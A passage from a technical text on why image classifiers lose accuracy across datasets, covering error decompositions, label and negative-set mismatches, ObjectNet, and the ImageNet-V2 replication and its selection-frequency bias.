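|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posed | 60% | 10% | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| Street | 40% | 40% | 70% | 20% | 30% |
| Night | 0% | 50% | 0% | none to measure | 50% |

The error on the training collection is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 11%. It rises to 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 20 = 15.5% with the mix of pictures in S and the training labels, and to 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 30 = 22.5% with the same mix and the test labels. On the test collection, it is 0.1 × 5 + 0.4 × 30 + 0.5 × 50 = 37.5%. Of the total rise of 26.5 points, 4.5 come from a greater share of familiar but harder pictures, 7 from the change of labels, and 15 from pictures that were rare or absent in training.

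Real pictures aren't sorted into kinds with known shares, so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to estimate the probability that a picture came from the test collection. With equal numbers of pictures from each collection, this probability should be 1/7 for a posed picture, 1/2 for a street picture and 1 for a night picture. They weight each training picture by its probability of coming from the test collection, and each test picture by its probability of coming from the training collection. Night pictures get a weight of zero, and the two weighted error rates are the 15.5% and 22.5% above.

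The new labels lower the score by 7 points on S, where 70% of the pictures are street pictures. Street pictures make up only 40% of the test collection, so the new labels lower the score there by 4 points. If the test collection also used a different rule for labelling night scenes, the resulting drop would be included in the 15 points, because there are no night scenes with training labels to compare.

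Cai and colleagues tried the method on census records, where they knew what had changed, and on satellite images. The figures below are percentage points of extra error.

| Training data → test data | Familiar but harder inputs | Change in labels given inputs | New or rare inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia → Maryland, education left out | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| People up to 25 → all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
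| Too many people up to 25 → all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Older satellite images → newer ones, ordinary training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Older satellite images → newer ones, adversarial training | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

In the census tests, the classifier predicted whether a person had a job. The first test used training data from West Virginia and left out education. Education affects employment and is higher in Maryland, so people with the same recorded details had different chances of having a job in the two states. The method attributed most of the drop in accuracy to this difference in labels. Adding education to the West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%, without any training data from Maryland. When the training data contained nobody over 25, the method correctly attributed the drop to unfamiliar inputs, and retraining on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.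 When the training data contained few older people, giving them more weight was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

The satellite test is the closest to the case of photographs, and also the most awkward. Comparing raw pixels doesn't work, so Cai and colleagues compared the features in each network's second-to-last layer. They trained one network in the ordinary way and one with an adversarial method called DANN, which pushes a network towards features that look alike in the older and newer images. The two networks' performance dropped by about the same amount in total. The method attributed none of the ordinary network's drop to labels, but most of the DANN network's. Both networks used the same pictures and labels, so the difference can't come from the labelling rule. More likely, DANN's features left out details that mattered for the label. A large label term therefore doesn't prove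 that two collections define their classes differently, because the features may be missing something relevant, as the census records were without education.

Cai and colleagues also state that the decomposition is not valid if the two collections share no inputs. An evaluator could easily miss a lack of overlap, because an imperfect second classifier will rarely give a probability of exactly zero. The procedure will still produce three numbers, but they would be based on a handful of odd pictures. Caltech101 and PASCAL come close to having no overlap. For pairs like that, it is safer to change one part of the experiment at a time and measure how the score changes.

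### Changing only the negatives

The negative set is the easiest part to change. Torralba and Efros trained car and person detectors on each of their six collections and tested them twice, both times with positives from the detector's own collection. The negatives came from that collection in one test and from all six in the other. Each test used 20,000 negatives, so chance AP stayed the same.

| Object and negatives | SUN09 | LabelMe | PASCAL | ImageNet | Caltech101 | MSRC |
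|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, own | 67.6 | 62.4 | 56.3 | 60.5 | 97.7 | 74.5 |
| Car, pooled | 53.8 | 51.3 | 47.1 | 65.2 | 97.7 | 70.0 |
| Person, own | 67.4 | 68.6 | 53.8 | 60.4 | 100 | 76.7 |
| Person, pooled | 52.2 | 58.0 | 42.6 | 63.4 | 100 | 71.5 |

The SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL detectors lost 15% to 22% of their AP. The cars and people were no harder to recognise than before, so the loss must come from detectors mistaking things in the other collections' negatives for cars or people. Torralba and Efros report no drop for the other three collections, although by their own figures MSRC lost 6% to 7%. They credit ImageNet's result to its varied negatives and suggest that Caltech101 and MSRC are too easy for the change to matter.

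Unlabelled cars in the pool probably don't explain the lower scores. LabelMe's volunteers may have missed some real cars, which would lower scores without any fault in the detectors, but this would presumably have hurt the ImageNet detector too, and its score went up. ImageNet's result also shows that negatives are only part of the problem. Its car detector averages 49.9 on the other five collections, against about 60 on ImageNet itself, and unfamiliar negatives can hardly explain that drop if pooling them does no harm.

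Tommasi and colleagues made the opposite change for cows, taking the cows from the test collection but keeping the negatives from the training collection. In the table below, each arrow goes from the AP with the test collection's negatives to the AP with the training collection's. The features are from the seventh layer of the DeCAF network.

| Trained on | VOC 2007 cows | SUN cows | ETH80 cows | MSRCORID cows |
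|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007 | 46.6 | 44.0 → 39.1 | 31.3 → 26.4 | 47.3 → 48.9 |
| SUN | 12.8 → 25.7 | 40.1 | 12.1 → 12.8 | 23.6 → 43.3 |
| ETH80 | 7.2 → 11.2 | 7.7 → 9.0 | 90.1 | 5.3 → 11.0 |
| MSRCORID | 14.1 → 69.4 | 39.4 → 55.1 | 10.4 → 47.4 | 97.7 |

The classifier trained on MSRCORID's tidy photographs raised its average on the other three collections from 21 to 57, so much of its apparent failure to recognise cows was a failure to reject unfamiliar things that weren't cows. The classifier trained on toy cows from ETH80 hardly improved, which suggests that it doesn't recognise other cows. The change made little difference to the VOC classifier and slightly lowered its scores on two of the three tests.

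The jump from 14.1 to 69.4 probably overstates the effect of familiarity. The native VOC classifier scores only 46.6 on VOC cows among VOC negatives, so a score of 69.4 on the same kind of cows suggests that MSRCORID's negatives are also easier. Testing the VOC classifier on VOC cows among MSRCORID negatives would have separated the two effects, but the published results do not include that test.

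### When a picture has more than one right answer

Tommasi and colleagues blamed VOC's low native scores on pictures with several objects. Whether such pictures are a fault of the dataset depends on how the experiment uses them. VOC's annotators marked every car, so if an experimenter labels a picture of a person and a car only as "person" and uses it as a negative example for "car", the error comes from the experiment. The experimenter can avoid this by checking all of VOC's labels for the picture.

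ImageNet has no such list, since each picture has one label out of 1,000. Its makers searched the web for a class name and then asked online workers whether each result showed that class. The workers didn't choose between classes and were told to ignore other objects. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) studied 10,000 pictures from ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing. They collected likely labels for each picture from ten classifiers, then asked annotators to pick a label for each object and say which object was the main one.

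More than a fifth of the pictures contained objects from at least two ImageNet classes. Classifiers' accuracy on these pictures was about ten percentage points lower than their overall accuracy. When Tsipras and colleagues accepted the label of any object in the picture, accuracy was almost the same for pictures with one object and pictures with several, because the classifiers had mostly named an object that was there.

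The classifiers had also learned which object ImageNet would name. In 650 of the 2,156 pictures with several objects, most annotators chose a different main object from ImageNet's. Classifiers still gave ImageNet's label far more often than they would by picking an object at random. For example, ImageNet labels a picture "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, when people consider the military uniform the main object. Tsipras and colleagues suggest classifiers learn that a uniform often appears in pictures labelled "pickelhaube", while a pickelhaube rarely appears in pictures labelled "military uniform".

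In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) measured the same problem across all 50,000 validation pictures. They collected suggested labels from a range of classifiers and kept the original label wherever all the classifiers agreed with it. For the remaining 24,889 pictures, five people judged each suggested label. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures. They dropped the other 3,163 pictures because no label survived. The procedure can't catch an error that all the classifiers share with ImageNet, so it probably understates the problem.

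With several valid labels per picture, Beyer and colleagues could calculate how often an unbiased guesser, choosing at random among them, would pick ImageNet's label. For "desktop computer" pictures, the guesser would pick it 29.9% of the time, because most of them also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Noisy Student, one of the best classifiers of the time, picked it for 71.1% of them, and VGG16, a much older network, for 60.0%. Across 253 ambiguous classes, the strongest classifiers also picked ImageNet's label more often overall than the unbiased guesser would.

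This is a dataset quirk because part of a classifier's score comes from guessing which search term retrieved the image, even if its object recognition is perfect. That skill doesn't help on a dataset collected another way. Beyer and colleagues found signs that it had become more important over time. Among the weaker half of their classifiers, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet's original labels went with a gain of 0.86 points on the new labels, compared with only 0.51 among the stronger half.

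A newer relabelling gives a rough idea of how much this matters for classifiers trained on other data. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators to draw boxes around objects in the whole ImageNet validation set, and revised the class definitions along the way. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. They also found that 33.3% of the images had several valid labels and 3.8% contained no ImageNet class. The table compares EVA-02, an image network trained on ImageNet's labels, with GPT-5.4, a general model from OpenAI.

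| Pictures and labels used for scoring | EVA-02 | GPT-5.4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All valid pictures, original labels | 91.3 | 72.5 | 18.8 |
| All valid pictures, new labels | 91.4 | 77.6 | 13.7 |
| One label, and it matches the original | 96.9 | 80.9 | 16.0 |
| One label, and it contradicts the original | 35.6 | 46.1 | −10.5 |

Relabelling removes about five points of the 18.8-point gap between the two models. EVA-02 gains almost nothing from the correction, presumably because it had already learned ImageNet's labelling patterns, including the errors. EVA-02 falls behind the other model on the 2,763 pictures where one new label replaces a different old one. The gap can't be attributed to transfer alone, because the two models differ in far more than their training data. The annotators also saw suggestions from other AI models, which may have biased the new labels towards such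 models. Even so, the reversal in the last row would be hard to explain if ImageNet's labels had no quirks to learn.

Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every object, but the results depended on how hard each person looked, so they settled on objects that stand out at first sight. Tsipras and colleagues had found several labels in about 22% of their sample. Part of the gap between 22% and 33% comes from such choices, because the number of correct labels for a picture depends on the labelling rules.

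### ObjectNet and the task set-up

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet*, a test set meant to break the usual link between an object and its surroundings. They paid people to photograph objects at home, following instructions that randomised the object's rotation, the background and the camera's viewpoint, so a chair might lie on its side in a bathroom. ObjectNet has 50,000 pictures in 313 classes, 113 of which match ImageNet classes. The objects are mostly centred and unobstructed, which should make them easier to recognise.

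Classifiers trained on ImageNet did 40% to 45% worse on the matching ObjectNet classes. Barbu and colleagues checked that these 113 classes are only slightly harder than average within ImageNet, so the choice of classes explains little of the drop. They attribute the drop to ObjectNet's random rotations, backgrounds and viewpoints. But ObjectNet also differs from ImageNet in who took the pictures, where, and for what purpose. Because ObjectNet records the rotation, background and viewpoint for every picture, an evaluator can check this explanation with the source held fixed, for example by comparing chairs in normal and odd positions within ObjectNet.

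ObjectNet, however, offers no native classifier, because it has no training set and its terms forbid fine-tuning a model on its pictures. Barbu and colleagues made an exception for their own experiments and found only small gains. Those gains are weak evidence that the transfer gap is small and that most of the drop comes from a harder test. ObjectNet's 50,000 pictures in 313 classes amount to about 160 per class, compared with over a thousand in ImageNet, so a classifier fine-tuned on part of ObjectNet is a poor substitute for a native one.

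Ali Borji raised a different objection in *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021). Barbu and colleagues had given classifiers the whole scene, where the posed object may be small and other objects may be visible. If a teapot stands on a table, a classifier that answers "table" is marked wrong even though the table is there. Borji cropped the pictures to the labelled objects and ran the classifiers again. Accuracy was 20% to 30% higher than in his own tests on whole pictures, and 10% to 15% higher than the figures Barbu and colleagues had published. The comparison with the published figures is more cautious, and it leaves a large gap. Borji concluded that classifiers still do very badly on ObjectNet.

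Part of the original drop, then, came from the mismatch between naming the one object the photographer had in mind and naming something in a scene. A fair comparison requires cropping both collections, because cropping itself can lower accuracy. On ImageNet, Volkov and colleagues found that showing classifiers only the largest labelled object lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points, because the classifiers could no longer use the background. If cropping had a similar effect on the classifiers Borji tested, comparing cropped ObjectNet pictures with whole ImageNet ones would overstate the remaining gap.

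Wrong labels seem to explain little of it. Volkov and colleagues looked at pictures on which two large models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, gave the same answer. That answer contradicted the corrected labels 5.3% of the time on ImageNet pictures from the matching classes, and contradicted ObjectNet's labels 9.0% of the time. If the excess comes from errors in ObjectNet's labels, at least 436 of 18,574 pictures, or 2.3%, are mislabelled. This assumes that the two models are wrong together equally often on both collections. They may well be wrong together more often on ObjectNet, which shows objects such as chairs lying on their sides. In that case, some of those 436 labels are correct, and the count mixes label errors with the effects of differences between the pictures.

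### Different rules for the same label

Sometimes two datasets use the same word for different things. Tommasi and colleagues matched up the classes of twelve datasets in 2014 and found that a "bat" was an animal in most but sports equipment in SUN. A "saddle" was for a horse in Caltech256 and part of a bicycle in SUN. Two of SUN's "skateboards" were snowboards. ImageNet had a single class for tennis shoes and sneakers, while Caltech256 had a class for each.

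Such cases are easy to spot by looking at the pictures. Tommasi and colleagues handled other mismatches by using a broader class, such as "bird" for pigeons, flamingos and ostriches. This makes the labels consistent but may introduce covariate shift, for instance if one dataset's birds are mostly flamingos and another's are mostly pigeons.

Chest X-rays are a harder case, because a layperson can't see that two hospitals mean different things by "pneumonia". In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (2020), Cohen and colleagues argued that classifiers transfer poorly between X-ray collections because the labels shift, not the images. They compared how well classifiers scored with how much they agreed, and found some that agreed with one another yet scored poorly. If classifiers from different collections make the same prediction for an X-ray and its label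 differs, the label is a plausible source of the error. But the classifiers may share a mistake, and images from different hospitals do differ in ways that a classifier can exploit. A stronger test would have one panel of radiologists label images from every collection using a single written definition. If the gaps in performance then closed, that would show that differences in labeling had caused them.

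### An order for the controls

Evaluators should check class definitions first, because some of the other checks are meaningless until the definitions match. For every shared class, they should look at pictures from both collections, read any labelling rules, and drop or merge the classes that conflict. If "bat" means the animal in one collection and the sports equipment in the other, training a native classifier on that class won't produce a useful measurement.

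The next step is to check the scoring. If pictures contain several objects, the test should accept any valid label or use only pictures with one object. Then the task needs to match, with the same cropping and the same number of possible answers on both sides. After that, both tests should have the same share of positives, and classifiers should be scored with each collection's own negatives as well as with a common pool. Only after these steps is it worth training a native classifier, on as many pictures as the classifier from the other collection had, to find the transfer gap. If the collections overlap enough, the decomposition by Cai and colleagues can divide the remaining gap.

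It is best to report the score after every step, because the causes interact and how much each control seems to explain depends on which controls were applied before it. For instance, accepting any valid label will recover less after cropping, because cropping has already removed most of the other objects.

Two problems remain even after all of this. Where a kind of picture occurs in only one collection, nobody can tell from the existing labels how the other collection's annotators would have labelled it. The only remedy is to have one group of people label pictures from both. The second problem is that, even when the labels agree completely, a transfer gap doesn't show whether the classifier relied on a quirk. A classifier that fails on night scenes may have relied on a quirk of its daytime training pictures, such as a bright sky above the car, or it may have learned the shape of a car well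 enough, but the shape may be hard to make out in the dark. Either would produce the same transfer gap if a native classifier had learned to use headlights. Telling them apart requires changing the sky in a daytime picture and checking whether the classifier's answer changes.

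## Rebuilding a test set from the same kind of source

Going from Caltech101 to PASCAL changes the source, the labelling rules, the negatives and the share of positives all at once, while a replication tries to keep them all the same. Researchers find out how an existing test set was built and repeat the steps to collect new pictures of the same classes from the same source, labelled by the same procedure. ObjectNet was designed to be unlike ImageNet, but a replication should be so similar to the original that classifiers score about equally well on both. If they don't, a different task or a different definition of "car" is unlikely to be the reason.

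The design cannot detect every kind of dependence on quirks. If a quirk comes from the procedure, the new pictures will have it too, and a classifier that relies on it will lose no accuracy. For example, on a replication that follows ImageNet's labelling procedure, classifiers can still score higher by guessing which of several objects in a picture the label names, the habit that Beyer and colleagues measured. A small drop in accuracy would therefore be weak evidence that classifiers don't rely on quirks.

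### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) replicated two of the most heavily used test sets in the field and found large drops in accuracy. One was the test set of CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Its makers took the pictures from Tiny Images, a set of 80 million web pictures filed under about 75,000 nouns, and paid students to pick out the ones that fitted each class. Recht and colleagues drew new pictures from Tiny Images, matching the original mix of nouns within each class. Two of them selected the pictures, following the instructions originally given to the students. The new test set, CIFAR-10.1, has 2,000 pictures.

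For ImageNet, they repeated the process of building the validation set, since most researchers test on it. They searched Flickr for photographs uploaded in about the same period as the originals and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which ImageNet's makers had also used. Each worker saw the definition of a class and a grid of 48 pictures, and selected those that showed the class, ignoring clutter and other objects. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is called its selection frequency.

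Every grid also contained a few pictures from the original validation set, so Recht and colleagues could estimate selection frequencies for those too. For each class, they drew ten new pictures whose selection frequencies matched the distribution among the originals. They checked the pictures by eye and removed any that were wrong. The resulting 10,000 pictures are called ImageNet-V2.

All the classifiers did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet classifier in the study fell from 83% to 72%. When allowed five guesses per picture, it fell from 96% to 90%, about the level the best classifiers had reached five years earlier.

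### Three gaps

Write L for a classifier's error rate, S for the original test set and S′ for the new one, and D and D′ for the distributions they come from. Recht and colleagues split the difference between the two error rates into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The first part is the adaptivity gap. Researchers who try many versions of a classifier on the same test pictures, and keep the best, get a score that overstates how well it does on pictures in general. The second is the distribution gap, a systematic difference between the two sets of pictures. The third is the generalization gap, which here is only the effect of chance in picking the new pictures.

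Chance explains very little of the difference in accuracy between the original and rebuilt test sets. With 10,000 pictures, a 95% confidence interval for a classifier's accuracy extends at most one percentage point either way, and a 99.99% interval extends at most two.

The other two gaps are impossible to tell apart with a single classifier, so Recht and colleagues compared classifiers from about a decade of research. If the newer ones owed their high scores to tuning on the old test pictures, their lead should shrink on new ones. It didn't. The classifiers kept nearly the same order, and their accuracies in percent lay close to a straight line:

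CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the original pictures went with a gain of more than one point on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the distribution gap between the two sets of pictures was the main cause of the drop in accuracy.

A slope above 1 might suggest that newer classifiers cope better with change, but a test that is harder by the same amount for every classifier would produce it too. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of this. Each picture has a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, and the classifier gets the picture right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation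 σ, the classifier's accuracy on that set is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Raising μ lowers the quantity in the outer brackets by the same amount for every classifier. Accuracy then falls by many points for classifiers in the steep middle of the curve and by few for those near the top. Inverting the curve converts each accuracy back to the quantity in the outer brackets, which puts the scores on the probit scale. The last column of the table does this for the published accuracies and gives the size of the shift.

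| Test set | Classifier | Original | New | Drop in points | Drop on probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 11.0 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 0.45 |
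| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 0.32 |

The five CIFAR-10 classifiers all shifted by 0.44 to 0.47, although their accuracy drops range from 2.9 to 12.5 points. A fixed increase in test difficulty therefore explains the slope of 1.69 without any gain in robustness. The shifts also show no sign of growing overfitting, which would have made them larger for the newer classifiers. On ImageNet, the shift is slightly smaller for the two oldest methods than for the other three, so overfitting could account for a point or two of lost accuracy, but not for a drop of 11 points. Comparing models over many test sets would better show how general the pattern is.

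The classifiers' order and the slope don't rule out overfitting that inflated every score by about the same amount, because both would look the same if reusing the test set had done this. Recht and colleagues concede this and suggest that makers of future datasets collect extra test images at the start and keep them hidden for several years. This would remove the distribution gap and leave only the effect of reuse.

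They also tried retuning the classifiers, training on part of the new test set, and training and testing on different splits of the old data. None of these explained the size of the drop. Training on new pictures comes closest here to using a native classifier, and because it didn't eliminate the drop, the result suggests a harder test more than a transfer gap. But this is weak evidence, since CIFAR-10.1 has only 2,000 pictures.

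### How strictly the workers agreed

The best evidence for a distribution gap comes from two further versions of ImageNet-V2. Recht and colleagues drew all three versions from the same pool of Flickr pictures and changed only the selection rule.

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|---|
| Same spread of frequencies as the originals | 0.73 | −11.8 |
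| Any picture with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten with the highest frequency in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The choice of rule changes accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the range covered by all the convolutional networks in the study that came after AlexNet. Recht and colleagues had checked all three sets for wrong labels, so the difference comes from the rule, a choice that few papers would describe in detail.

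Judging by a straight line between the last two rows, classifiers score as well on the original test set as they would on new pictures with an average selection frequency of about 0.90. But the original pictures' average selection frequency was only 0.71, lower than that of any new version. Either the original pictures are easy for a reason unrelated to selection frequency, or the frequencies measured for the two sets aren't comparable.

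### Matching on a noisy measurement

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue for the second explanation in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. They illustrate the problem with two piles of coins, pile A, whose coins always land heads, and pile B, whose coins are fair. Someone who wants to match pile B to pile A flips every coin ten times and keeps the coins from B that land heads every time, about one in a thousand. The kept coins match those in A on the only measurement available, but each will land heads about five times in the next ten flips.

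A picture's true selection frequency is the share of all possible workers who would select it, and ten workers' votes give only a rough estimate. Most pictures from a Flickr search fit their class poorly, so a candidate with a measured frequency of 0.75 is more likely to be a worse picture whose estimate came out too high than a better one whose estimate came out too low. The opposite is true of an original ImageNet picture with the same measured frequency, because ImageNet's makers had already removed the bad candidates. Matching pictures by measured frequency therefore counts the two as equally good. Each estimate is unbiased, since the votes for any given picture average out to its true frequency, but choosing pictures by their estimates introduces bias.

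Engstrom and colleagues worked out the size of the effect in a simplified case. True selection frequencies in the pool of candidates follow a beta distribution, Beta(α, β), which is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Those in the original test set follow Beta(α + 1, β), which lies a little higher. Each candidate gets n votes, and the replicators accept it with a probability proportional to how much more common its measured frequency is among the originals than in the pool. The true frequencies in the new test set then follow the mixture

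n/(n + α + β) × (distribution of the originals) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × (distribution of the pool)

With ten votes and α = β = 2, the weights are 10/14 and 4/14, so the new set behaves as if 71% of it came from the intended distribution and the rest from the unfiltered pool. The average true frequency is 0.6 in the originals and 0.5 in the pool, so it is 0.57 in the new set. The new set's measured frequencies still match those of the originals exactly.

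The formula follows from how acceptance depends on the votes. With these numbers, perfect matching would accept a picture with true frequency s in proportion to s, so a picture at 0.9 would be nine times as likely to get in as one at 0.1. Matching on ten votes accepts a picture in proportion to the number of votes it gets plus two, which averages 10s + 2, so the ratio falls to 11/3. More votes reduce the bias slowly. With 40 votes per picture, a tenth of the new set would still in effect come from the unfiltered pool, and no finite number of votes removes the bias completely.

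Recht and colleagues could not have found the problem by comparing averages, because they would have been checking their choice of pictures with the same votes they used to make it. Engstrom and colleagues therefore collected new votes from 40 workers per picture. Each grid mixed ten original pictures, ten from ImageNet-V2, 22 other Flickr pictures and six controls from other classes. Workers selected the originals 85.2% of the time and the ImageNet-V2 pictures 80.7%, whereas the ImageNet-V2 pictures had previously been two points ahead.

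Both figures are well above those from 2019, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid more and admitted only workers with good records. The workers did not know which set a picture came from, so the change shouldn't have favoured either set. The raw votes from 2019 point to the same bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five votes per picture instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points. When they matched on five of the votes and checked the result against the rest, the votes used for matching overstated the selection frequency by 2 to 3 points.

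They then estimated how classifiers would have done on ImageNet-V2 if its true selection frequencies had matched those of the original pictures. To do this, they took each classifier's accuracy on new pictures at each selection frequency and weighted it by how common that frequency is among the originals. Using the 40 new votes without correction, this reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. But 40 votes are still noisy, so a weaker form of the same bias remains. The jackknife, a standard correction that estimates bias by leaving out one vote at a time, reduced the drop to 4.6. Fitting curves to the unseen true frequencies reduced it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. By that estimate, a difference in selection frequency accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points.

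The 3.6 figure depends on the shapes Engstrom and colleagues chose for the curves, though it changed little when they made the curves more or less flexible. They name two further biases that could still make it too high. Some workers select pictures more readily than others, which adds noise that the correction ignores. The original pictures have also passed two rounds of judging, several years apart and by workers whose standards may have differed slightly, while the new pictures have passed only one.

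The correction also affects the argument about overfitting. The slope of the line for ImageNet falls from 1.13 to 1.01 (± 0.09), so newer classifiers now gain about as much on the new pictures as on the old, rather than more. If they had become steadily more overfitted, they would gain less on the new pictures.

### Harder for whom

If this is right, most of the drop on ImageNet-V2 comes from the test being harder, in the sense that fewer workers selected its pictures. Classifiers lose about eight points of accuracy when selection frequency falls by 4.5 points. We can't tell whether that is a fault in the classifiers without knowing whether people would lose as much.

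In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) had five people do the full task. Three of them first marked as right or wrong every answer that 72 classifiers had given on about 40,000 pictures from both collections, so a picture could have several correct labels. All five then trained on ImageNet's classes, using other pictures, and labelled a random mixture of 1,000 originals and 1,000 pictures from ImageNet-V2. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which each gave a correct label.

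| Classifier or person | Original | ImageNet-V2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 |
| FixRes, trained on a billion Instagram pictures | 95.5 | 89.6 | 5.9 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 0.8 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 0.8 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | −0.5 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 0.9 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 0.7 |

The test used 1,000 pictures from each collection, which is too few to reliably detect a drop of a point or two in a person's accuracy, but enough to detect the drop of five to eight points that all the classifiers had. The contrast between people and classifiers is sharpest for the 590 classes of inanimate objects, where the best person got more than 99% right on both collections, while the best network got 95% on the originals and 89% on the new pictures.

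The five people were all authors on the study. Three had seen the test pictures months earlier, and all five helped review the final labels. This may have raised their scores, but it should have done so about equally on both collections. The new pictures evidently contain enough information for someone who knows the classes well to label them. Casual workers select them less often and classifiers get them wrong more often, perhaps because both do best with typical views.

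Shankar and colleagues did not correct for selection frequency, and Engstrom and colleagues did not allow several correct labels. The two adjustments probably overlap, since a picture that might show either a lakeshore or a seashore is likely to get fewer votes and to have more than one acceptable label. Subtracting both from the original drop would therefore remove too much.

### How much comes from the labels

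*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024), a later reanalysis that tested 315 classifiers, attributes much more of the drop to pictures with several valid labels. With one accepted label per picture, accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points on ImageNet-V2. When any valid label counted, the drop was between 0 and 11 points, and 78 of the classifiers lost less than one point. On a third score, which allows a classifier as many guesses as the picture has labels, the drop was between 0 and 6 points. The formula printed for that score cannot have produced these results, because it counts every class that is neither in the picture nor among the guesses as a correct answer. That would put all the classifiers close to 100%, but the scores in the paper's tables are around 70%.

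A bigger problem is that different people labelled the two collections. For the originals, Anzaku and colleagues used the 2020 relabelling by Beyer and colleagues, in which 16% of the pictures have more than one label. For ImageNet-V2 they used their own labels from *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), in which 48% do. Much of this difference must come from the labellers, though Anzaku and colleagues attribute it to the pictures. Volkov and colleagues found several labels for twice as many of the originals as Beyer and colleagues did. When Shankar and colleagues had the same people label a sample of each collection, 30.0% of the originals and 34.4% of the ImageNet-V2 pictures had more than one label, as Anzaku and colleagues report. The longer lists of accepted labels for ImageNet-V2 give classifiers more ways to be right there, which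 artificially shrinks the gap. Shankar and colleagues used the same labellers for both collections, so the drop of 5 to 8 points they measured is the safer estimate.

Two papers from 2026 are about errors in the labels. Volkov and colleagues ran the same check on ImageNet-V2 as on ObjectNet, using the 6,801 pictures on which their two large models agreed. The models' shared answer differed from the label 11.15% of the time, compared with 4.74% on the original pictures, and they infer that at least 436 of the new labels are wrong. But they scored the original pictures against corrected labels, so the comparison doesn't show that ImageNet-V2 is worse labelled than the original test set was before the correction.

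Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, examined the pictures that all 66 classifiers got wrong. The original test set has 1,892 of them, and 61% of those with a clear verdict are mislabelled. On ImageNet-V2 the figure is 67%. Pictures that look extremely hard are thus mostly mislabelled in both collections, which is a good reason not to use them to test robustness. But wrong labels can explain the drop only if ImageNet-V2 has more of them in total, and neither paper establishes that. Wrong labels also can't explain the results of Shankar and colleagues, who judged each answer by the picture itself and still found a drop for every classifier.

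### Choosing pictures by their captions

If strict selection by eye makes a test set easier, dropping that step should make it harder. Shirali and Hardt (2024), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, rebuilt ImageNet without anyone looking at the pictures. They used LAION-400M, a set of 400 million pictures and their accompanying text, collected from web pages between 2014 and 2021. A picture went into a class only if its text contained one of the class's names in WordNet, the dictionary database that supplied ImageNet's classes. The text also had to be close in meaning to the class's name and definition, because a name can have more than one meaning. "Puma", for example, is another name for the cougar, but on the web it usually refers to a brand.

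To measure closeness in meaning, Shirali and Hardt used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for a picture and its caption. They removed pictures whose text fitted more than one class and pictures that had the class name written in them. The result, LAIONet, has 822,000 pictures in 915 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Classifiers trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 points lower on LAIONet than on ImageNet when every class had equal weight. Weighting the classes by how common they are in LAIONet lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points. That second loss comes from the change in class proportions, and the same weighting also lowers accuracy on ImageNet's own pictures.

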